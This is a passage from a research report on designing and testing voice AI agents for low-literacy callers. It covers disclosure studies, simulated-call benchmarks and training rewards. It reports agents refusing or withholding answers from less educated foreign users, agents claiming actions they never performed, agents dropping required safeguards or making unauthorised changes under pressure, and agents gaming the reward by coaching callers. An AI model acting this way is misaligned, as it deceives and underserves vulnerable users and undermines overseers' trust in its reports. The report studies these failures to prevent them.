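An agent may also respond that it doesn't know something it would tell another user. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Each question followed a short biography of the user, which varied in education, English proficiency and country.

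On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. Accuracy fell most for users who were both. On science questions, the results varied more by model. GPT-4's drop for less educated users was small and not significant, while in one comparison Claude's accuracy fell from 95.6% with no biography to 69.3% for a less educated Iranian user.

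Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when no biography was given. The other two models showed no such rise. When "Alexei", a Russian villager, asked when ovulation usually happens, Claude refused to answer, saying that this had nothing to do with fishing or folk music, and suggested asking a doctor. In another case, it said that it couldn't answer confidently because the subject was outside "life experiences in your small village". Claude knew the answer and gave it to other users, although this refusal sounds like honest doubt.

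These models are more than two years old, and the biographies were caricatures in written English, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge. Callers also wouldn't normally give a biography. But a transcript can reveal schooling through grammar and dialect, and an agent that remembers past calls may hold something close to a biography. Before launch, a health line should put the same questions to its agent in educated and uneducated speech and compare the answers and referrals. It should treat a referral that only villagers get as a fault, even if the agent words it politely.

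### What happens when callers learn it is a machine

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo and colleagues, 2019), the best-known experiment, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to get a sales call from a human or a chatbot. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. Telling customers before the conversation that they would be talking to a chatbot reduced purchases by more than 79.7%. These customers were curt and saw the bot as less knowledgeable and less caring.

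Companies have an interest in that number, but customers aren't always worse off when they don't buy. The experiment is also seven years old, and customers with experience of AI reacted less strongly, so the effect may have shrunk for most people. It could still be large for first-time callers, who have the least experience.

A more recent experiment found a much smaller effect. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* reports on 11,000 truck drivers in China who got calls from a freight company's voice bot offering them a load. The online appendix by Xu, Dai and Yan gives the differences from a bot that didn't disclose and spoke plainly, in percentage points:

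| Version of the bot | Drivers who responded | Drivers interested in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Said it was AI | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Used fillers such as "that, uh" | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Said it was AI and used fillers and interjections | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Disclosure cost the company responses but no measurable interest. Most of the drivers it lost may not have wanted the load anyway.

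The wording of the disclosure was weak. The bot introduced itself with a Chinese phrase that means "intelligent customer service", then said in its next turn, "I am the dispatcher". A driver could easily think that a human dispatcher had come on the line, so the experiment doesn't show how drivers would react to a clear statement that they were talking to a machine. The version with fillers raises the same concern as before, because it makes the bot sound human again just after it has disclosed that it is a machine.

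People may mind an AI voice less when they want what the call offers. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, with humans making the hiring decisions in every group. The study shows that an AI voice needn't ruin a call that matters to the person being called, though it did not test disclosure.

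People also hang up at the start of a call for reasons other than hearing the word "AI". In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), the share of people who stayed past the introduction rose from 42% to 59% after technical improvements. Even then, 29 of the 70 people who picked up hung up during the introduction. A service that loses callers early should check for audio problems and delays before concluding that the word "AI" is the cause.

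### What "AI" means to someone new to it

For some callers, "I am an AI" may make the agent more believable. *ASHABot* (2024) studied a chatbot for community health workers in India, many with little education. The workers weren't sceptical of its answers and saw it as an authority. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) reviews earlier work in which such workers knew little about AI but often treated its output as infallible. They also widely misread even simple charts meant to explain that output. A first-time mother has less medical knowledge than these trained workers to check an answer against.

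Other callers may not know what the term refers to. In the Bangalore banking experiment, a few people answered a recording with "Yes Sir". *Evaluating Trust in the Context of Conversational Information Systems* (2021) tested four versions of a farming voice bot with five people who had little English literacy. The participants preferred the more personalised versions with a female avatar, and gave higher ratings when the bot understood them correctly. The sample is too small to be more than suggestive, but good speech recognition could also lead callers to trust the bot's advice, even though understanding callers correctly doesn't make the advice correct.

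Research with blind users suggests that wrong spoken answers are hard to notice. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites a study in which blind and low-vision people, when they believed an object recogniser, were almost as certain of its wrong outputs as of its right ones. Another study found that users often blamed their own photograph for a mistake. Callers with little schooling could similarly blame their accent or their question. The agent should therefore take the blame explicitly, by saying "I made a mistake" rather than "I didn't understand you".

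Services also need to be careful how they check whether callers have taken in the disclosure. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of people who saw an AI label before a text chat remembered seeing it, but so did 29.5% of people who had not been shown one. A service that asks "Did I tell you I'm a computer?" will therefore get many false yeses, so "Who are you talking to now?" is a better question.

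In the same experiment, 98% of people without the label already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added almost no information. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce persuasion. An agent that sells loans should therefore say both that it is an AI and that it is trying to sell a loan.

### When to say it, and how

The argument for early disclosure is that people can't be expected to recognise an AI by themselves. The ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a Brisbane radio host who took several minutes to realise that "Daniel", who was calling about property, was an AI. In that time, a woman on a health line could have described symptoms that she would tell only a nurse, or only a machine, without knowing which she was talking to. Luo and colleagues found that fewer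 sales were lost when disclosure came later, but that is a poor reason to wait, because late disclosure may work because the customer has already been won over. Some laws require disclosure in any case.

A badly worded disclosure can also do serious harm. If a mother hears "This is an automated artificial intelligence system" and hangs up because it sounds like a scam, she may miss advice that would have helped her child. The experiments so far don't show how often this would happen, because they measured sales and freight, and none recruited people who can't read. In *Justification for AI Use*, Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a trial to test whether fewer callers hang up if the disclosure includes a sentence explaining why the company uses AI.

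Better wording can meet most of the objection without delaying the disclosure. When someone rings a clinic's line, the agent could say:

> Hello, this is the clinic's phone line. I am a computer, not a nurse. I can answer questions about you and your baby, but I can be wrong. To talk to a nurse, say "nurse".

The caller first hears that she has reached the right place, then what she is talking to, what it can do and how to avoid using it. "Computer" is probably clearer than "AI" for someone new to both, but a team should test the local words with real callers. The last sentence is true only if a nurse is available.

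None of these experiments tested how often an agent should repeat the disclosure. Once is not enough if the phone changes hands, because the new listener won't have heard it. The agent should also repeat it before giving medical advice with serious consequences, and whenever a caller seems to think it is a person. If a caller addresses it as "doctor", it should immediately say that it is a computer, even if that interrupts the caller's story.

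A useful trial would randomly assign first-time callers to different openings and follow them past the first minute. It should count hang-ups. It should also give some callers an answer on a harmless subject that the agent says is doubtful, and record whether they check it with someone. An opening that keeps everyone on the line but leaves them believing every answer would then score badly.

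## Simulated calls to current voice agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from phone menus, systems operated by hidden experimenters, and literate people using screens. In 2026, several teams tested current voice agents by having other AI systems phone them thousands of times. These tests show how often an agent mishears a name, skips a required step or claims to have done something it hasn't, but they can't show how a person who can't read would fare.

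### How a simulated call works

The simulated caller is usually a language model with a synthetic voice. Researchers give it a private goal, such as replacing a lost card, and the facts a real customer would know. They give the agent under test only instructions and software tools connected to a working database of invented customers. They reset the database before each call, so they know what it should contain at the end.

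*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model judge both the conversation and the record of what the tools did. The conversation shows whether the agent read out someone's address before confirming who was calling, which a check of the final database alone would miss. The tool record is needed to tell whether a statement such as "your card is frozen" is true.

*Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviewed 91 evaluations and found that only 13 check an agent's actions or their results. Ten of those 13 use a simulated caller or environment.

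### Getting one value exactly right

*Tau-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tests a small job that most services depend on. The agent calls a customer to ask for a value missing from their record, then saves it. The 200 tasks cover ten types of value. The agent is told that the record must be exactly right and that it can ask for spelling, but it decides when to check.

Each task runs once in normal conditions, once with background noise and a poor connection, and once with interruptions and restarts. An agent succeeds at a task only if it saves exactly the right value all three times. Systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI succeeded on 14–41% of tasks. A text-based agent got all 200 right, so the difficulty lies in hearing and correcting the value, not in understanding the task.

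Ray and Barres then instructed the same systems to ask for the value, have the caller spell it or read it back, correct any mistake, get confirmation and then save it. Success rose by 14–31 points, to 37–54%, and calls took 21–28 seconds longer. The extra time is worthwhile for a payee's name that a bank will use for years. But even with these instructions, the best system failed on 46% of tasks.

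The type of value made a huge difference. These are some of the results without the prescribed steps:

| Value | Right in all three conditions |
|---|---|
| Dates | 60% |
| Phone numbers | 47% |
| People's names | 30% |
| Addresses | 10% |
| Email addresses | 8% |
| Medicines | 2% |

The figure for medicines is one success in 60. The ten types did not include amounts of money, which are probably closer to phone numbers than to medicines, but someone should test this before relying on it.

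#### Checking without repairing

The systems' first attempt at a value was wrong 42–69% of the time. OpenAI's system (with reasoning set to high) and Google's were more likely to check a value when it was wrong, checking about two-thirds of their wrong values and half of their right ones. xAI's checked nearly everything.

When agents checked a value they had got wrong, they ended up with the right one only 24–37% of the time. The simulated caller corrects any wrong read-back, so the caller rarely caused these failures. Agents often kept the wrong value or made up a new one. Among 347 wrong first attempts, the agent ended with the right value in 10% of cases with no check, 26% with a read-back, 24% with spelling and 35% with both. The agents chose which values to check, so these figures don't prove that one method works better than another.

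The earlier payment example assumed that the agent repairs every mistake a caller catches. If it repaired only 37% of them and sent the rest anyway, about 80 of every 1,000 payments would be wrong instead of 50. Amounts may be easier to repair than names, but a caller's "no" helps little if the agent gets the value wrong again. After a second failure, the agent should hand the call to a person instead of saving its best guess.

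Agents also failed to adapt to the caller's voice. Each system's success rate differed by 15–28 points between its best and worst voices, yet no system checked more often with its worst voice. Across systems, the Mildred voice did significantly better than the Priya, Mamadou and Arjun voices.

Errors accumulate, as in FormBharo's benchmark. Even with the prescribed steps, the agent got every value right in only 53% of calls that collected three values. In calls with two or three values, telling the agent immediately that a value was wrong and letting it retry raised the share of fully correct calls from 64% to 82%. A bank can do this for an account number it already holds, but a clinic enrolling a new mother usually has no correct answer to compare with.

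### When the caller can't spell

The prescribed steps depend partly on spelling, a skill that many low-literacy users don't have. The simulated callers spell accurately whenever the agent asks. Someone who can't read may not know how to spell a sister's name, and asking could embarrass them or lead to a guess that the agent treats as strong evidence.

Spelling also fails with callers who spell well. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 278 customer-service tasks and found that they misheard names and email addresses even when the caller spelled them letter by letter. This often stopped the agent from verifying the caller, and without verification it could not do the rest of the task.

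*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) found that many systems built from a separate speech recogniser, language model and speech synthesiser often failed to respond to spelled words and short utterances. Because "yes" is a short utterance, a confirmation can fail even when the caller answers properly.

No one has tested the prescribed steps with callers who can't spell. There are several possible substitutes:

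| Substitute | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Playing back saved contacts | Paying someone again | Doesn't help with a new payee |
| Choosing between two or three options | Similar names, medicines, "fifteen or fifty" | The right answer may be missing |
| Keypad digits | Phone numbers, amounts, dates | Callers mistype, and names have no digits |
| Searching for names that sound alike | Finding a person in a register | May find the wrong person |

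The keypad helps least with the details that speech recognition handles worst. Agents already capture phone numbers and dates better than anything else, and callers can't enter the name of a medicine on a keypad. A caller can still use the keypad to identify a person indirectly, by entering Halima's phone number and having the agent say the name on the account. The caller then only has to recognise the name, not spell it.

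A clinic could give the agent a list of the medicines it has prescribed to the caller. The agent could then ask, "Is it the iron tablet, the one for malaria, or neither?" It should always offer "neither", because a polite caller who hears two wrong options may pick one. Ray and Barres took the medicine names from a standard vocabulary but didn't show it to the agents, so their result may understate how well agents would do at a clinic with good records.

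In a larger test of sound-alike matching, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, simulated calls to an electricity company whose software accepted a name if it sounded roughly like the one on the account. Almost 30% of successful calls (336 of about 1,140) depended on this matching. The method, Soundex, keeps a name's first letter and groups similar consonants, so it rejects "Kamila" for "Camila".

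In that test, the caller also had to give an account number and another detail, so a loose match on the name did little harm. A loose match would be dangerous as the only check on a payee, since Soundex gives Halima and Helen the same code. A bank could use it to find likely contacts, then ask the caller to choose one.

### Saying one thing and doing another

*VAmoS Bench* simulates a bank's card line. Eleven agents each took 300 calls from customers who wanted to freeze, cancel, replace or activate a card. About a third of the scenarios put the agent under pressure, for example by having the caller pretend to be a bank employee. Agents handled 43–71% of calls correctly.

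Meyer and colleagues reviewed the judge's explanations for 1,290 failed requirements and found at least 27 mismatches between what an agent said and what it did, involving ten of the 11 agents. In 14 cases, nothing in the tool records supported the agent's claim. In four, the agent contradicted what a tool had just returned, and in nine it announced something too early or misdescribed the account. One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but it had only ordered the new one.

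That is less than 1% of calls, but it is a minimum, because the review counted a mismatch only if the judge had described it, and most of the requirements didn't test truthfulness directly. Even at this rate, a bank that took 10,000 calls a day would give about 80 callers each day a false account of what it had done.

The same fault also appeared in *τ-Voice*, where an agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without using any tool. Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed calls, and in 12 of them they classed the agent's first serious error as an invented statement of some kind.

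Conversely, an agent can do the right thing but speak the wrong value. Bogavelli and colleagues point out that a caller who hears a wrong confirmation code can't tell from the context that it is wrong. In *τ-Multilingual*, Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026) checked 72,164 spoken turns and found audible errors in numbers, dates or currency in 1,094 of them (1.5%). A read-back can therefore be wrong even if the software passed the right amount to the synthesiser. A payment service could avoid many of these errors by playing amounts from recorded clips, as older phone systems do.

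#### The satisfied caller

In the electricity test, the simulated caller could hear the agent but not see the account. It marked 2,072 calls as satisfactory, but 1,122 of these (54.2%) had failed. A caller who hears "your payment is recorded" can't tell whether the agent recorded the right amount or recorded a payment at all.

A literate customer may find the mistake later in an email or on a bill, but a caller who can't read has only the agent's account to rely on. The 54% of those calls that failed include calls where the agent left out a required figure or broke a rule, not only calls where it lied. This failure rate still shows that a company can't measure safety by asking callers whether they are happy.

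A follow-up call after each transfer, like the one proposed for standing permissions, would help if the amount and the payee's name came directly from the bank's ledger, not from the same model.

### Required steps under pressure

The card agent's instructions require it to offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before replacing it. Agents handled 1 of 33 calls correctly when callers demanded a replacement without the freeze, and 13 of 33 when callers were impatient and tried to skip the offer.

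Agents did far better at resisting obvious tricks, passing all 33 calls in which the caller invoked a branch manager to get around the identity check. It seems agents can recognise an attack but drop a protective step when an ordinary customer is in a hurry. *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports an agent making unauthorised changes for an insistent caller.

Even if customers are entitled to refuse a freeze, the agent had to offer it so that the customer could refuse knowingly. A caller who says "just send it, quickly" could similarly lead an agent to skip a read-back, and that caller may be the one who needs it most.

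Putting a confirmation step in the software is safer than putting it in the agent's instructions. In the electricity test, the tools blocked new accounts until the caller had passed the identity check, and agents respected that restriction on 99.0% of calls. A payment tool could likewise block the payment until the agent has played the exact amount and payee and received an answer. The caller might still not listen, but an impatient caller couldn't persuade the agent to skip the step.

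Locking the tool doesn't control what the agent says. In the card test, agents often refused to act for an unverified caller but then told the caller which detail was wrong. They passed only 13 of the 33 calls that tested for this. On a shared phone, a relative could use such hints to get into the account.

### Newer models, longer calls and television

The electricity test ran in late September 2026 and included more recent models. xAI's Grok Voice completed 44.7% of calls, Google's Gemini 3.8 Live 40.1% and OpenAI's GPT-Live 39.2%. The weakest of the 14 systems completed 17.3%. These rates are lower than those in the card test, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. Meyer and colleagues chose difficult combinations of two to four requests, added background noise to most calls and used a different set of agents.

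The models are improving. Gemini 3.1 Live, connected the same way as Gemini 3.8 Live, completed only 25.6% of the same tasks. Newer releases may already do better than the best system in these tests, which still failed more than half of its calls.

The setting of a call mattered as much as the model:

| Condition | Calls completed, all systems |
|---|---|
| Quiet | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
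| Café chatter | 27.4% |
| Television | 8.6% |

Agents answered the television or treated it as the caller. Relatives talking in a one-room home might cause similar errors. This is another reason for the agent to read back the payee and amount, which it may have taken from someone else's speech. The agent could also ask the caller to turn the television down.

Completion fell from 56% on calls with two requests to 24% on calls with four. The calls with more requests also involved different tasks, so the number of requests may not explain the whole drop. But agents sometimes failed to carry out an action the caller had just confirmed, because the caller had moved on to the next request. An agent that handles money should finish one action and report the result before it takes the next request.

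A single good demonstration is also weak evidence of reliability. Bogavelli and colleagues ran each of their 213 scenarios five times. One system solved 81% of them at least once, but its estimated chance of solving a scenario five times in a row was 22%. Someone who sends money home every week needs a system that works consistently.

### Indian languages

*VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 6,000 spoken requests in English and six Indian languages. The requests were recordings of synthetic speech, not live calls. The best system filled in the details of a request correctly 60.6% of the time in English and 39.2% in the Indian languages.

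Much of the gap came from the speech recogniser. When the researchers supplied correct transcripts, accuracy rose by at least 24 points in the languages other than Hindi. A recogniser built for Indian languages achieved roughly half of that gain in most of them. A service in Tamil or Marathi should therefore try such a recogniser before paying for a larger language model.

These were fairly small open models, and the leading systems now seem much better in Hindi. In *τ-Multilingual*, which covers six languages, task completion in Hindi was within 3.2 points of English. Korean was 14.7 points behind and Mandarin 8.4, largely because agents mixed up family and given names when they looked up an account. *τ-Multilingual* includes no other Indian language, so the Hindi result may not carry over to Telugu or Bengali.

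The Hindi callers also spell words in Latin letters, using phrases such as "R for Rajdhani", though even a caller who reads Hindi well may not know the Latin alphabet. In a small trial with 30 shopping tasks, Ray and colleagues stored customers' names in Hindi script instead of Latin script. One system's success rate fell from 63% to 37%, while another's stayed at 60%. An Indian bank or clinic should test its agent on the script its records use.

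*MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) covers Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu, but tests only the language model, using text instead of audio. One scenario comes unusually close to the people this reference is about. A dairy cooperative's agent phones a Gujarati farmer to ask how much milk she will bring that evening. She will bring none because a cow is ill, and the agent has to record zero and the reason without pressing her to change her mind.

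Six of the seven models chose the right tool about equally often, yet their overall scores differed by up to 24 points. Callers would notice some of the differences. GPT-5.2 said nothing 2,672 of the 2,765 times it used a tool, and a caller who hears silence while money is moving may hang up or ask again. In 43 of 60 Hindi conversations, Qwen3.8-27B wrote mostly in Latin letters, which a Hindi synthesiser can't pronounce properly.

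### What simulated callers can show

In the three *τ* tests, the simulated caller receives the agent's words as text, so in effect every caller can read. The simulated caller can't mishear a read-back, and it can see the difference between two names that sound the same.

The simulated callers are also unusually helpful. Ray and colleagues describe theirs as more patient than real users, with perfect memory. Simulated callers don't say "yes" out of politeness or fear of the bank, so none of these tests measures the false-yes rate. Their accents are synthetic too, and real ones could have different effects. In *τ-Voice*, accents cut one company's completion rate by 18 points and another's by one.

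The simulated callers also make mistakes. Bogavelli and colleagues had to rerun 12% of calls in a sample of four systems because the caller made an error. Meyer and colleagues excluded 305 of 4,200 calls for similar reasons. Companies that build or test voice agents produced most of this research, and they have an interest in which problems look important.

The completion rates therefore don't predict how often a real service would fail. Real callers might have simpler requests, and some would complete a call that a simulated caller couldn't. But an agent that can't correct a name with a caller who spells perfectly and corrects every mistake is unlikely to do better with one who can't spell and says "yes, yes".

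Researchers could simulate a more difficult caller who can't spell, accepts 37% of wrong read-backs, as the drivers in the confirmation experiment did, and sometimes passes the phone to a relative. The 37% would be assumed rather than measured, but the test could still compare "Is that right?" with "How much should Halima get?" before anyone risks real money. The question that worked better would then need a trial with low-literacy users and, after launch, regular checks on a sample of real calls.

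## Training an agent to ask, explain and wait

A developer can build careful behaviour into an agent in three ways. The quickest is to write it into the prompt, the instructions a model gets before each call. Training has a deeper effect because it changes how the model tends to behave. The third way is to add separate software that holds a payment or enrolment until certain conditions are met.

Prompts help, but not enough. In the simulated calls, agents with detailed instructions still saved wrong values and skipped required steps.

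### NJFun: learning when to confirm

Researchers were training phone systems to make this choice more than 20 years ago. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes NJFun, a phone line about things to do in New Jersey. NJFun needed an activity, a town and a time of day from the caller. It could ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or ask for each detail separately, and after each answer it could confirm what it had heard or move on.

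NJFun made each choice from a short summary of the call so far, called the state. The state had seven features:

- whether NJFun had greeted the caller
- which of the three facts it was working on
- how confident the recogniser was, or whether the caller had confirmed or rejected the value
- whether it had a value yet
- how many times it had asked
- whether it was listening for any answer or only for certain words
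- whether there had been trouble earlier in the call

These features combine into 62 states that can occur in a call, and NJFun had two sensible actions to choose from in 42 of them. That makes 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies, too many to test one by one.

54 AT&T employees made 311 calls in which NJFun chose between the two actions at random. A call earned +1 if NJFun searched its database for exactly the right activity, town and time, and −1 otherwise. Singh and colleagues used the logs to estimate which states each action tended to lead to, then calculated which action had the higher expected reward in each state.

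In 124 calls with 21 new callers, the share of tasks completed exactly rose from 52% to 64% (p = 0.059, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance). A looser measure that gave partial credit improved significantly. Callers' ratings didn't change significantly, so a team relying on satisfaction scores would have missed the improvement.

NJFun's learned policy mostly confirmed when the recogniser's confidence was low, with a different cut-off for each fact. The reward did not depend on call length, so saving time did not increase it. If skipping a confirmation did help, it was probably because confirming can also go wrong, for example when the recogniser mishears "yes".

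Task completion fell from 66% to 55% on callers' first two tasks, though this could be chance, and rose from 46% to 69% on their next four. Singh and colleagues suspect that the policy suited people who already knew the system, because most of the training calls came from them. A payment line trained mostly on calls from regular users could likewise confuse first-time callers.

The researchers could also score NJFun's calls only because they had told each caller what to ask for. A bank knows what its customers agreed to, but that isn't always what they wanted.

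### Practising on invented customers

Simulation solves that problem because the developer writes the caller's goal. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (Bao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba trains a voice model on practice tasks, each with a working database, software tools, business rules and a simulated caller.

In one task, Emily Carter wants to hold a refundable fare on a flight to Tokyo. Before placing the hold, the agent must check that seats remain, read back the flight, date, fare class, price and expiry date, and get her explicit agreement. Afterwards it must tell her the reference number and when the hold expires.

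When the call ends, the scorer checks whether the database is right, then whether the agent changed anything it shouldn't have, and finally whether it followed the rules of the conversation. Passing one check doesn't make up for failing another, so a correct booking doesn't excuse a missing read-back. In some tasks the right outcome is no change, so the agent also practises refusing.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. Bao and colleagues compare whole calls, single turns, and different continuations from a saved point in the middle of a call. The continuations help because the score for a whole call often doesn't show which decision made the call go wrong.

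#### Speaking before the tool has finished

A caller who hears nothing while a tool runs may think the line has dropped. Bao and colleagues therefore label each turn in which the agent uses a tool to show whether a short acknowledgement, such as "Let me place that hold", is *required*, *disallowed* or *optional*. For instance, a rule that the agent should speak only before the first of several tool calls becomes a label on each turn. The scorer checks whether the acknowledgement comes in the right place, and whether it is too long, repetitive or in the wrong language.

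The scorer also penalises premature promises and never rewards a claim of success before it is true. These rules target the mismatches between what the agent said and what it did in the simulated bank and electricity calls. Bao and colleagues still separate what a model has learned to do from what the software permits: "A spoken promise is neither proof of execution nor an authorization token."

#### What improved, and what didn't

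The new model completed 82.0% of tasks on Alibaba's adaptation of *τ-Voice*, in which the model hears speech but answers in text, up from 78.4% for the previous version. In a separate test, the new model responded to background speech 13% of the time, down from 73%.

But when a user interrupted, the new model carried on with what it had been saying 13% of the time, up from 3.5%. A model that has learned to ignore the television may also ignore a caller who breaks in with "No, five hundred!" Anyone training an agent to handle payments should measure both how well it ignores background noise and how often it responds to interruptions. Bao and colleagues didn't test the parts of the training separately, so it's unclear how much the labels or the rule about early claims contributed.

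Emily's script also contains a line that weakens the lesson: "If the assistant reads the details back to you, confirm them." If she followed it literally, she would confirm the wrong flight number too. The agent would still fail the task because the database would be wrong, but it couldn't learn which question would have caught the mistake.

### A layer that can hold the action

Latif and colleagues tested the third option on recorded audio. In their design, the model can only propose an action, and a separate layer decides whether to act, wait, ask or stay silent. That layer uses estimates of who is speaking, whether they are talking to the agent, how clear the words are and how risky the action is. It follows readable rules, such as waiting if the speaker hasn't finished, and asking if the action is risky and the words are only fairly clear. When two rules are equally strong, it follows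 the more cautious one.

The recordings came from smart glasses, which pick up both requests to the assistant and side talk (speech meant for someone else). The table shows results for one base model on recordings that Latif and colleagues hadn't used for tuning.

| Set-up | Side talk acted on | Valid requests served |
|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 41.2% | 88.4% |
| Best prompt, which had the model reason about who was speaking to whom | 19.4% | 84.7% |
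| Separate layer, if every question works | 7.9% | 84.6% |
| Separate layer, if 80% of questions work | 7.9% | 79.0% |

Other versions of the layer that used the same kinds of evidence acted on 7–10% of side talk and served 83–85% of valid requests, again assuming every question worked. The layer gave similar improvements with two other base models. A simpler rule that asked only when the words were unclear hardly helped and still acted on 36.5% of side talk.

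If one question in five fails, the layer serves about six fewer valid requests per 100 than the best prompt. That loss is acceptable for payments but not for requests for clinic hours. The layer also asked a question in about a third of side-talk recordings, so in a one-room home the agent could repeatedly interrupt family conversations.

Training can work better than the layer on a problem that developers know about in advance. Latif and colleagues cite a model trained to ignore commands from the wrong speaker, which stayed silent for 91.3% of those commands, while their layer did so for 65.8%. They note that such a model doesn't account for how risky the action is, and suggest feeding its output into the layer. This seems right, since the two approaches are compatible.

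These tests used fairly small open models, and no real person answered any of the layer's questions. Phone calls also differ from smart glasses. The case for locking the payment tool, as the electricity company's software did with new accounts, doesn't depend on these percentages.

#### Dividing the work

The following division is a proposal for a payment or enrolment line:

| Place | What to put there | Why |
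|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Local words, the opening, the order of questions | Staff can change it the same day |
| Training | Noticing confusion, rephrasing, waiting, admitting mistakes | No list of rules covers every caller |
| Separate layer | No payment until the agent has played the exact amount and payee and the caller has answered | The model can't skip it |

The layer also needs a way out, so after two failed attempts it should pass the call to a person.

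### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Most banks and clinics will build on a model that another company has trained, so that company's guidelines matter.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but considers it a fault to check in more than necessary on simple tasks. Claude should also avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when someone asks for them. However, the model usually can't tell whether a mistaken transfer would severely harm a particular caller.

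A company that deploys Claude can restrict what it does but can't instruct it to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, a rule that protects only callers who think to ask.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, states that the user and the model should share a clear understanding of what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask (OpenAI, 2025). The model should minimise irreversible effects and prefer actions it can undo itself. If the user may have made a mistake, it should lean towards asking before doing anything costly. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that OpenAI also expects models to fill in missing details themselves while controlling their real-world effects.

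OpenAI warns that too many trivial confirmations "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests", which is also the worry with a confirm-everything policy.

OpenAI's example wouldn't work in a voice conversation. Before booking a business trip, the model lists six items, including a $4,000 budget and permission to use a saved account, and then asks whether it should go ahead. That is too much to approve with one "yes" for someone who can't look back over the list.

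Both companies want their models to take context into account. OpenAI tells models to assume, unless instructed otherwise, that users have the goals and preferences of an average, reasonable person, and to avoid asking trivial questions. A user who can't read may have average goals and preferences but still need to be asked a question that a literate user would find trivial.

It is safer to describe the channel to the model than to tell it that its callers have little education, because that kind of cue led to worse answers in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' tests. The description could be, "Everyone on this line is listening. Nobody can see a screen or look anything up later." Every caller then gets the same careful treatment, and the model doesn't have to guess who can read.

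These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI says its production models don't yet fully follow the spec, so developers have to test for the behaviour their service needs.

### A reward for one payment call

A team that trains its own agent has to express "be careful" as a numerical reward. The reward proposed below has illustrative weights and uses the same scale as the action threshold, on which a correct payment scores 1 and a wrong one scores −10.

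*R* = *A* + 0.5*U* − 5*L* − 0.1*T* − 0.1*Q*

- *A* is the final state: 1 for the right payment, −10 for a wrong one, and −0.5 if a genuine request ends with no payment.
- *U* is understanding, the share of questions that the caller answers correctly after the call, such as "Who got the money?" and "How much?"
- *L* is 1 if the agent said anything false about what it had done, and 0 otherwise.
- *T* is the time the agent spent talking or processing, in half-minutes.
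- *Q* is the number of needless questions.

A question is needless if the caller has already answered it clearly, or if no answer would change what the agent does. A check that confirms the agent's understanding isn't needless, and an agent that lost points for it would learn to stop checking. *T* excludes the caller's pauses, because otherwise the agent would learn to hurry people who need to think or ask a relative.

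Here is how the reward would score five versions of the call about sending fifteen hundred to Halima:

| What happened | *A* | Understanding | False claim | Time | Needless questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right payment after one good question | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Right payment after three needless questions | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 1.00 |
| No payment, and the agent says so | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.20 |
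| Right payment, but the agent says "sent" before the bank replies | 1 | 0.5 | −5 | −0.1 | 0 | −3.60 |
| Five hundred sent after a false yes | −10 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −9.85 |

In the fourth call, the money arrives and the caller is happy. The penalty is still right, because the agent didn't know the payment would succeed when it spoke, and next time the payment might fail. In the last call, the caller knows who got the money but not how much, so *U* is a half.

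The agent will exploit any gap in the scoring. It could coach callers ("Remember, fifteen hundred") or end calls with confused people before anyone can test them. Someone other than the agent should therefore ask the questions, vary the wording and count a hang-up as zero understanding. Testing every live caller would be tiresome, so the tests work best on practice calls where the team has set the task, as in NJFun.

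The reward also favors paying even when too many payments are wrong, and better questions won't fix that. If good calls score 1.40 and wrong payments −9.85, the agent does better by paying than by stopping as long as fewer than about 14% of its payments are wrong, an error rate no bank should accept. Raising the penalty for a wrong payment to 100 cuts that threshold to about 1.6%, but it makes training less stable because errors become rare and dominate the score when they occur. A firm limit on wrong payments therefore belongs in the separate layer.

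### Why "the user said yes" is a bad target

A company could avoid this effort by rewarding the agent whenever the caller agrees, because the log already records the caller's answer and agreement looks like consent.

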